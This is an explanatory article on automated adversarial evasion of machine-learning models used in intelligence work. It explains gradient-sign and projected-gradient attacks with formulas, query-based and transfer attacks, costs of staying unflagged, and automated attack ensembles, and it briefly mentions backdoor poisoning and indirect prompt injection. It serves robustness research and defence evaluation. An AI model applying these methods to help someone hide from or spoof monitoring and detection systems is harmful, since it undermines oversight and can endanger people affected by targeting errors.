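# Automated Evasion of AI Models Used in Intelligence Analysis

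## Analytic models in intelligence work and what evading them means

Intelligence services use machine-learning models to sort through the images, radar returns, recordings and documents they collect and pick out the small part that a person should look at. Evasion means altering a vehicle, a recording or a text so that the model misjudges it but a person would still recognize it. The evasion is automated when software finds the alteration, usually by calculating which changes affect the model's output most.

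Intelligence services depend on the models because they collect so much data. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

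### What the models do

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was using machines to sort speech well before the current generation of AI. Documents from its former contractor Edward Snowden describe technology that transcribes private conversations and identifies who is speaking (The Intercept, 2018). One NSA tool, VoiceRT, let analysts search recordings by keyword. It was designed to index a million pieces of audio a day and to identify languages, dialects and speakers, according to a series on voice search in SIDtoday (2015), an internal NSA newsletter, that became public that year. The last article in the series invited analysts to imagine coming to work and finding the best five intercepts at the top of the queue. An analyst who works through such a queue in order may never hear the recordings that the model ranked lowest.

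For imagery, the best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that the software company Palantir develops. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone feeds for objects of interest and mark each one with a yellow box, and a human analyst then checks the label. The version that US Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users in 2026, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

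Maven also handles text. Its language models answer questions about documents that users upload, and a former Maven technology chief has said that such models can look for patterns across thousands of detections from the vision models. In October, when every Marine Corps command gained access to Maven, Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that, according to defense officials, the system processes about 6 million pages a day.

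The Israeli military's use of commercial AI is the other case with detailed reporting. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that the military uses AI to search intercepted communications and surveillance for suspicious speech or behaviour. Microsoft's Azure cloud service transcribes and translates the material, which the military can then check against its own targeting systems, according to a later AP report in Fortune. In the version published by The Korea Times (2025), an Israeli intelligence officer described using Azure to find a conversation between two people inside a 50-page document, or to find people giving each other directions. Each step in this pipeline feeds the next, so if the transcription gets a word wrong, the search for that word fails.

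Accounts differ on how much analysts already rely on the models. Analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, sorted 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, its director said in Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Yet NGA's former director for analysis, Pierson (2026), writes in *Sensing the Threat* that American analysts still mostly scan imagery by hand. She wants machines to make the first pass by default, with manual scanning as an exception that someone has to justify. Her paper argues for faster adoption, so she has reason to stress how little has changed. The change she proposes matters for evasion because a fooled model wastes some time when a person still scans everything, but can lead analysts to miss the finding when the model goes first.

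The phrase "intelligence-grade" has no standard definition. Pierson uses a similar term, "targeting-grade" identification, which requires validating a model's outputs across sensors, conditions and time. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reported that NGA has opened a 90-day process for accrediting companies' vision models for national security use. A model could do well on ordinary imagery and still fail on imagery altered to fool it. Here, "intelligence-grade" refers to any model that a service relies on to decide what its analysts see, regardless of the model's quality.

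### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category, such as "vehicle" or "not a vehicle". It usually computes a score, often from 0 to 1, that rises as the input looks more like the category. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input whose score reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, a truck that scores 0.8 goes to an analyst and a boulder that scores 0.3 goes into storage. Maven's video detectors score many regions of each frame in the same way and draw a box around those that reach the threshold.

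A false negative, or miss, occurs when an image shows a truck and the system does not flag it. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the system flags an image with no truck in it. The false-negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of images that show a target, and the false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of images that do not. In surveillance, images without a target usually far outnumber those with one, since most of what a satellite photographs is fields, roads and roofs.

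Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so no setting is neutral. Pierson notes that American agencies have little doctrine on how to handle a model's confidence scores.

Let s(x) be the score of an input x and t the threshold. To evade the model, the truck's owner wants an altered input x′ that still shows the truck but for which s(x′) < t. The alteration only has to lower the score from 0.8 to 0.49; it does not have to make the truck resemble a boulder.

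Whether an answer counts as an error also depends on the question. Pierson points out that for many analytic purposes it is enough to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing a target needs to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian designs. An adversary could do damage by making a model misidentify the type of tank, even if the model still correctly identifies the object as a tank.

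### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The current vocabulary for attacks on such models comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model that is already in use. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The taxonomy classes the harm as an integrity violation, because the system keeps running but gives the answer that suits the attacker. The opinion site The Cipher Brief published a hypothetical case by a former head of digital transformation at the CIA, in which a pattern on a vehicle causes a drone's vision system to mistake the vehicle for civilian infrastructure, without anyone breaking into a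 computer.

Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker inserts or alters some of the training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the finished model is faulty. The risk grows when services mix secret sources with commercial and public data, because outsiders can write to public sources. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* addresses this risk. One variety of poisoning, the backdoor, also involves evasion. The attacker uses the training data to make the model react to a particular pattern and later puts that pattern in an input, so the attack needs control of both the training data and the input.

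In model extraction, an attacker submits inputs to a model and uses the answers to work out how it is built or to make a copy, without changing the model itself. The NIST taxonomy classifies this as a privacy attack. Popular accounts use the term loosely. The same piece in The Cipher Brief describes researchers "stealing" facial recognition models when they had recovered the faces in the training data, which is data reconstruction by Vassilev and colleagues' definitions. The distinction matters for evasion because a copy of the model helps an attacker fool the original much more than a set of recovered faces does.

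Finally, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model and its training data, and researchers use it mainly to test the worst case. A black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, since the attacker may be able to use the same interface as any customer. That reasoning applies better to a commercial cloud service than to an intelligence agency, because people under surveillance can seldom submit a picture to the agency's model and see the score. They usually have to prepare an evasion without seeing whether it worked.

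These categories apply to what the taxonomy calls predictive AI, which includes classifiers. The taxonomy covers generative models, such as the language models in Maven, separately and lists different attacks for them. One is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a document that the model will later read.

### Hiding and deception

An evader can cause a model to produce false negatives or false positives. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Defense, describes a hypothetical contest in which one side (Blue) uses AI to search for a valuable object that the other (Red) tries to protect. Red can use stealth, deception or both. Stealth causes false negatives, so that the object never comes up. Deception uses decoys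 to cause false positives, which take up the time of Blue's analysts and may eventually lead Blue to ignore its own system.

False alarms and misses have different effects because people in the RAND scenario review only positive detections. A reviewer can reject a false alarm within minutes, but nobody reviews a miss. Analysts overwhelmed by false alarms also know that something is wrong.

In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding attacks pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies, because the attacks require a great deal of knowledge and because cheaper methods of concealment often work better. This conclusion does not extend to decoys, since they left deception for future work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference.

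False alarms can also cause serious harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and a human wrongly judged it to be a threat. Nobody had set out to deceive the system. An adversary who wanted to cause such an error would need only to put the wrong object where the model would detect it.

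Homeland Security News Wire describes another case, in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The commentary uses the case to illustrate the risk of combining different sources of data.

### A day's queue in numbers

Suppose a service collects 100,000 images a day, and 50 of them show a target. Its model flags 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,950. An adversary then alters its vehicles in a way that cuts the detection rate to 20% without changing anything else.

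| | Ordinary day | Day with evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the model catches | 45 | 10 |
| Targets the model misses | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Images that reach analysts | about 1,045 | about 1,010 |
| Share of all images the model judges correctly | 99.00% | 98.96% |

The service now misses most of what it was looking for, but the queue has shrunk by only 35 images, about 3%. Chance alone can change it by that much. If each empty image independently has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the daily number of false alarms has a standard deviation of √(99,950 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the queue would be 1,010 or fewer on one ordinary day in seven or eight. A monthly average would be steady enough to show a drop of 35, but evasion would not be the only possible cause. A fall in the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.965%, which a change in the weather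 might cause, would remove just as many images.

The size of the queue doesn't reveal the drop in detections, but analysts see it when they open the images and confirm 10 targets instead of the usual 45. However, a model that still catches 90% of targets would also deliver 10 if only 11 were there to photograph. The queue looks nearly the same whether an adversary has moved most of its vehicles away or hidden them. To tell which has happened, analysts need other evidence, such as data from another sensor or a check of the roughly 99,000 discarded images, which now include 40 targets.

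Decoys are much easier to notice, because 1,000 extra false alarms nearly double the queue, to about 2,045 images. They do harm because analysts' time is limited. If analysts can review only 1,045 images and take them in random order, they open about half the queue and see about 23 of its 45 targets, even though the model flags as many targets as before. Operators can shorten the queue by raising the threshold, but the model then misses more real targets, so the decoys still help hide them.

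## How an evasive input is computed

Hiding the truck in the earlier example from the model is a search problem. Let f be the classifier, x the original input, y its true label and S(x) the set of altered inputs the attacker may use. The attacker looks for an x′ in S(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y. Without the restriction to S(x), the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could use a picture of an empty field.

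Researchers usually define the permitted set by the size of the change. The most common rule lets the attacker change every pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between its darkest and brightest values, a change people rarely notice. This rule simplifies the mathematics, but it poorly describes what the owner of a real truck can do. Repainting the truck can change its pixels by far more than 8/255 but cannot change the pixels around it.

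The condition f(x′) ≠ y is either true or false, so it doesn't show which changes to x bring it closer to evading the model. Attack software therefore uses a loss, a number L(x, y) that grows as the model's answer gets further from the true label. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the attack as finding the permitted change δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. For a detector that compares a score to a threshold, the attacker can instead look for a change that lowers the score.

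In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, such as one type of tank in place of another. This is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer. In the truck example the two are the same, because "vehicle" has only one alternative.

### Following the gradient

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. The gradient has one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Existing neural network software can compute it, because training uses the same kind of gradient for the model's parameters.

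Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The method changes every pixel by the full budget ε, increasing it where the gradient is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative. This takes only one gradient calculation per image. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a small neural network misclassified 89.4%. That budget is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network misclassified 87% of the altered images.

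A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. After a full step of size ε the model may respond differently, and the direction that looked best at the start may no longer be best. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking smaller steps of size α and recalculating the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for a correction that moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that moves up in each of the first four steps has used its whole budget. If the fifth step pushes it up again, the correction returns it to 8/255 above its original value.

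A step-by-step search like this could get stuck at a mediocre solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images but at nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but conceded that their experiments could not rule out rare, isolated solutions that were much better.

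An attacker with full access to an undefended model nearly always succeeds. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, attacked 60 models that flag faces made or altered by AI. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, one of their two white-box attacks made the average detector miss 99.8% of the fakes it had previously caught, and the other nearly 100%.

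Projected gradient descent also works on models that answer questions about pictures. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, a small Google model that anyone can download. The model was shown a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. After 4 of 20 steps, "stop" still had the higher score, 13.1 against 11.8. After 8 steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 by 13.7 to 5.6. The same method also produced the answer "eject", which a designer who planned for "stop" and "go" might not have expected. NVIDIA tested only an attacker who has the whole model and knows the exact question. The attack is harder for an adversary who cannot predict what an analyst will type.

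### Why small changes add up

Suppose a linear model scores greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, which gives it 10,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results.

The attacker changes each input by 0.02, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. Each weight has a magnitude of 0.01, so each change lowers the total by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and 10,000 changes lower it by 2.

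If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, about half of these equally large changes raise the total and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the result is 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, so random noise moves the total by about a hundredth of what the attacker achieves.

Suppose the total is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a truck. A score of 0.8 then corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 and a total of 1.39. Random noise of size 0.02 typically leaves the score between 0.797 and 0.803, while the attacker's change of the same size lowers the total to −0.61 and the score to 0.35, below a threshold of 0.5. A change of 0.014 per input, less than 4 of the 255 brightness steps, would have been enough to push the score below the threshold. The noise would need a fluctuation of 69 standard deviations to do the same.

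If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift the sum by ε·m·n. Random noise of the same size shifts it by about ε·m·√n. The attacker's advantage over noise is a factor of √n, which grows with the number of inputs, but this does not show whether larger and more complex models are easier to fool.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks behave enough like linear models for the same arithmetic to explain their errors. The fast gradient sign method is exact for a linear model, and it raised the error rate of their linear classifier of threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%. Their network results also fit the distinction between random noise and directed change. A network trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86% of the adversarial digits, only slightly fewer than the 89%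 misclassified by an ordinary network.

Later evidence counts against the linear explanation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region of a network, and that the network's output bends more along the fast gradient direction than along a random one. Thousands of tiny changes can add up, but this does not fully explain why deep networks fail, even though gradient attacks work on them.

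### Learning from a model's answers

An attacker without the model's parameters cannot calculate a gradient but can estimate one if the model returns scores. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with random patterns. For each pattern u, the attacker submits the image twice, once with a faint copy of the pattern added and once with it subtracted, and compares the scores. The estimate is

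g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [ P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ]

where P is the score, n the number of patterns and σ their strength. Patterns that raise the score count towards the estimate, and patterns that lower it count against it, in proportion to their effect. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with g in place of the true gradient.

Against a standard image classifier, with a budget of 0.05 and a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, the method succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only its top label and that label's score, a variant of the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries. When the model returned only the label, the success rate was 90% and the median was 2.7 million queries. In that case, the software added random noise to many copies of the image and used the share that kept the desired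 label in place of the score. The researchers also ran a targeted attack on a commercial image-labelling service from Google, which returned scores for only a few top labels.

Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries, after the first 2,500, for one commercial image filter. At that price, the median attack would cost about $22 if the attacker sees full scores and about $6,500 if the attacker sees only labels.

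Other researchers found ways to search with labels alone that take fewer queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes the plan that most of these attacks share. The attacker picks a direction and changes the image far enough along it that the label flips. The attacker then finds the point where the label flips by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ten queries narrow this interval to about a thousandth of its original length. The attacker modifies the direction slightly and checks whether the label now flips after a smaller change. If it does, the attacker keeps the new direction, and the process repeats until the change fits the budget.

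The first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. A later one, RayS, needed a median of 328 queries to find a change of at most 8/255 on a standard network. That median can't be compared directly with the 2.7 million because RayS accepted any wrong label.

A count of queries leaves out part of the cost. Someone who tries to get a forbidden picture past a filter takes little risk when the filter lets a test image through, but may lose the account when it flags one. Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost as

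cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ the small cost of any query, Q_flagged the number that the filter flags and c_flagged the extra cost of each of those. In six existing attacks, between 50% and 84% of queries came back flagged. For RayS the median was 244 out of 328. The team then redesigned several attacks so that the search approaches the flip point from the safe side, in small steps, and incurs about one flag per measurement. This cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. In one case, though, the number of unflagged queries rose by a factor of at least 350. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), earlier attacks treated all queries as equally expensive, while the stealthy ones treated unflagged queries as free. Neither assumption is realistic, and its method lets the attacker set the ratio of the two costs.

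### Attacking a surrogate

An attacker who cannot query the target can train or download a surrogate, which is another model for the same task, then run a white-box attack on it and present the result to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this setting as one in which the attacker has the surrogate's parameters and gradients but not the target's, and sends the target no queries while preparing the attack.

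The approach works when the altered input transfers. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that models with different designs, trained on different parts of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, concludes that success depends on how similar the surrogate's decision boundaries are to the target's and on whether the attack finds changes that generalise. Attackers can improve their odds by attacking several surrogates at once, varying the image during the search, or targeting the features that a network computes in its middle layers, which different networks are more likely to share. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that none of these methods guarantees success for an attacker who doesn't query the target.

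An attacker can also combine surrogates and queries, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. The attacker can use the surrogate to find a starting point and refine it with queries, or use the target's answers as labels to train a better surrogate.

### RAND's five levels of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how much an attacker gains from each piece of information about the target. They trained a classifier for Blue, the side that searches, which labelled 73% of ordinary images correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving Red, the side that hides, different amounts of knowledge. Red trained its own surrogate in every case except the white-box one. Where Red lacked a piece of information, the researchers assumed that it guessed wrong.

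| RAND's name for the level | Red has Blue's training data | Red knows Blue's architecture | Red has Blue's parameters | Accuracy falls by | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box | Yes | Yes | Yes | 65 points | 8% |
| Incomplete full knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | 63 points | 10% |
| Minimal knowledge | No | Yes | No | 58 points | 15% |
| Partial knowledge | Yes | No | No | 57 points | 16% |
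| Black box | No | No | No | 55 points | 18% |

The white-box attack pushed Blue's accuracy below chance, which is 10% for ten equally common labels. The bottom of the table shows that the attack reduced Blue's accuracy by only 10 points less when Red knew nothing about Blue's data, architecture or parameters. To check whether this was a quirk, the researchers heavily blurred the images Red used to train its surrogate, as though Red had a different camera. Blue's accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%. The researchers concluded that knowing such details gives Red only a minor advantage and that Blue should weigh the cost of keeping them secret, although they expected the result to vary from case to case.

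The test was small. The researchers used a simple three-layer network as Blue's classifier because they had to train many models quickly, and publicly available models did much better on the same data. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. Red attacked 10,000 of them by changing every pixel digitally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the black-box attack may have done so well because CIFAR-10 is very uniform, so Red's surrogate ended up very similar to Blue's model. An adversary who uses public photographs to build a surrogate for a classified system could end up with one much less similar to its target. The study is now four years old, and the researchers recommended that the Defense Department run the same test on its real models.

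### Newer tests of transfer

Larger experiments since then show that transfer depends heavily on the match between surrogate and target. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine transfer attacks on 181 models. With ordinary surrogates, the attacks raised the average error rate of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers from 6% to 77%. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the average rose from 24% to 57%, and the best attack reached 71%. The models were trained on public data sets, so the surrogates usually shared the target's training images. An intelligence service's adversary would not normally have that advantage.

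The same attacks had little effect on models that developers had hardened against adversarial examples, raising the average error rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.3% to 14.8%. When the attacker also used a hardened surrogate, the average rose to about 21%. The best single attack with a hardened surrogate added 17.2 points, compared with 4.6 for the best with an ordinary surrogate. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target is hardened.

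In the deepfake study, Mamede and colleagues measured how often an attack succeeds when the attacker knows nothing about the target detector and picks one surrogate blindly. Their 60 detectors combined six standard network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general training before a network learns its specific task) and five sets of training images. They made adversarial examples on each detector and tried them on the other 59. Images made with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, fooled the other detectors 7.2% of the time on average. Images made with a second method, which optimises the change to survive small random rotations, shifts and noise, fooled them 19.5% of the time.

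These averages hide large differences between pairs. The researchers compared pairs of detectors that were alike in all measured respects except one:

| What surrogate and target share | Added success, AutoAttack | Added success, attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22 points | 13 points |
| Pretraining | 9 points | 21 points |
| Training images | 3 points | 19 points |

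Pretraining matters for secret systems because developers often start from a public pretrained network and then train it on their own data. If an intelligence service does this with classified images, an adversary may be able to start from the same network. Mamede and colleagues found evidence that the later training does not erase the weaknesses the two models would share. However, they studied only deepfake detectors without special defences and trained each configuration once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

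Using a single surrogate can also overestimate how well an attack transfers in general. Many researchers measure transfer by making all their adversarial examples on one ordinary network. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that under this procedure, changing the surrogate is enough to produce high success rates. A success rate from a single surrogate reflects the pairing of surrogate and target as much as the strength of the target, which is another reason to interpret RAND's 18% cautiously.

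### What feedback is worth

Mamede and colleagues also calculated how well an attacker would do by choosing the best surrogate for each image. They excluded surrogates that had the target's network design or its full set of training images, though surrogates could still share its pretraining. The average success rate was 64.5%, compared with 7.2% and 19.5% for a blind choice. They present this as an upper bound, because it requires knowing how the target responds to every candidate image. An attacker with access to the target could learn this easily by submitting the candidates one after another until one passed. There would be at most 80 per image, because the exclusions leave 30 or 40 surrogates for each target and there are two attack methods.

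An attacker can query a public malware scanner or image filter and see its answers, but cannot do this with an intelligence service's model. Suya and colleagues call this situation "no interactive access" and rate it the most difficult for an attacker. Their example is a malware author who cannot run the victim's scanner before sending the file. Fenaux and colleagues nevertheless regard transfer as the most realistic threat, because parameters are usually secret, limits on the number of queries can stop query attacks, and a transfer attack touches the target only once, when the attacker delivers the input. Both judgements can hold, because transfer is often the only method left to such an attacker but is much less reliable than an attack with feedback.

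An adversary can still look for feedback in how the other side reacts. If the other side strikes, stops or searches a vehicle, it probably detected the vehicle. A lack of reaction is harder to interpret. The model may have missed the vehicle, no satellite may have passed overhead, or an analyst may have seen the vehicle and nobody chose to act.

Suppose a service acts on one in twenty of the trips on which it detects a vehicle, and never on the others. An altered truck completes ten trips without incident. Even if the model detected it every time, the chance of this would be 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the driver has learned very little. That chance falls below 5% only after 59 trips without incident. Someone testing an altered file on a public scanner would learn whether it was detected from a single query. Label-only searches like RayS need hundreds of answers, so they are impractical at that rate,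 and any trip on which the truck is detected could lead to the loss of the truck and its driver.

An adversary without feedback can spread the risk by giving each vehicle a pattern computed on a different surrogate. If it has 50 trucks and each pattern has a 20% chance of success, it can expect about ten trucks to evade the model, but it will not know which ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a success rate measured on digital images would carry over to painted vehicles.

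Some intelligence systems are less closed than this, such as the Israeli military's transcription of intercepts on Azure. When an intelligence service rents a component that any customer can rent, an adversary may be able to test recordings on the same component, or a closely related one, and see the transcripts. This would give the adversary feedback on the first stage of the pipeline, though the later stages would remain hidden.

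## Automating the search for attacks

A gradient attack runs by itself once someone has chosen the method, the loss, the step size and the perturbation budget. Since 2020, researchers have automated more of those choices, and some now use software to write the attack as well. "Automated evasion" can therefore mean any of four tasks, which differ in what the software needs and how much work people still have to do.

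| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one evasive input | A known attack, a model to run it on, one input and a budget | One altered input | Pick the attack and its settings, and decide which changes are acceptable |
| Choosing and tuning known attacks | Several attacks, a model and a set of test inputs | The best result that any of the attacks achieves | Assemble the set of attacks |
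| Building an attack for a particular defence | The defence's code and the parts of known attacks | An attack program that fits that defence | Supply the parts, get the code to run and judge whether a failure means the defence is strong |
| Inventing an attack algorithm | Basic operations or existing algorithms, and a way to score candidates | An algorithm that also works on other models | Define the problem, the score and the limits of the search |

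### Finding one evasive input

Projected gradient descent, query attacks and surrogate attacks all automate the search for changes that fool a model. The software calculates the changes within limits set by a person. For a truck, the person decides which surfaces can be painted.

Most of these searches start afresh with every input. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning to train a model in advance, rewarding it when the changes it proposes work. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a model on text classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text.

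The 20 queries do not include training queries, which the researchers did not count because they trained offline against cheap models. They also trained each attacker on the same classifier it later attacked, which an adversary cannot do if the classifier is inside an intelligence service.

In a second test, the researchers attacked language models that write answers, after training the attacker on a cheaper stand-in. The trained attacker did better than an untrained version in all six settings and better than a strong automated rival in four. It used fewer queries than the rival in all six. No reward design or training setting was consistently best, so training in advance does not remove the need for trial and error.

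### Choosing and tuning known attacks

By 2020, researchers usually tested a defence by running projected gradient descent against it and reporting the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack. But a badly tuned attack finds few adversarial examples, which makes a weak defence look strong.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to remove the need for tuning. Their method, AutoAttack, became a standard test.

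Their first change was to the step size, which ordinary projected gradient descent keeps fixed. Steps that are too large overshoot, and steps that are too small make slow progress. AutoAttack's version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. The user only has to choose the number of steps.

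The second change was to the loss. Suppose a network gives three labels raw scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities, and the correct label gets 87%. Multiplying every raw score by 100 does not change the network's decisions, but it brings the probability of the correct label so close to 100% that a computer using ordinary precision rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow, so the network looks more robust than it is.

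Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, where logits are the raw scores:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct label, z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the formula gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5 after it. The formula needs a third score, so it does not work unchanged on a detector that only separates vehicles from everything else.

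AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. The attacks are deliberately different because each fails badly on some models.

| Component | How it searches | Largest gap to the best of the four on any model |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient towards any wrong label | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with the new loss | Follows the gradient towards each of nine wrong labels in turn | Less than 12 points |
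| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradient | 70 points |

The 89-point gap comes from one CIFAR-10 defence. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the defended model 89.5% accurate, while Auto-PGD with the new loss reduced its accuracy to zero.

Croce and Hein ran the four attacks with the same settings on 49 models from recent papers. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For one digit classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 64%, they measured 0%. They also ran a modified version of the attacks on defences that add randomness to the model, and again measured lower robust accuracy than reported.

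*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also automated the choice of attacks, replacing Croce and Hein's manual selection with a search for a good combination. AutoAttack is still in use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It applies the same four methods to every model, so it can miss a weakness that none of them exploits. Three of the methods need the model's gradients and the fourth, Square Attack, needs its scores, so an adversary without access to the target can run AutoAttack only on surrogate models.

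### Building an attack for a particular defence

Some defences block standard attacks without making the model's decisions any more robust. For example, a defence might round each pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. A very small change to a pixel usually rounds back to the same level, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, although a slightly larger change can still fool the classifier. An expert who reads the code will notice this and attack an approximation of the model that omits the rounding. An attack designed for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

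In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, leading researchers in the field, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning.

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the process in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They noticed that experts reuse the same parts, which fall into three groups: the attack algorithm and its settings, changes that make the network easier to attack, and the loss. Their tool, A³, searches through combinations of these parts. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, attacks that version, and then checks whether the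 altered images also fool the original. It adds attacks one at a time, choosing each for the images that the earlier attacks failed on.

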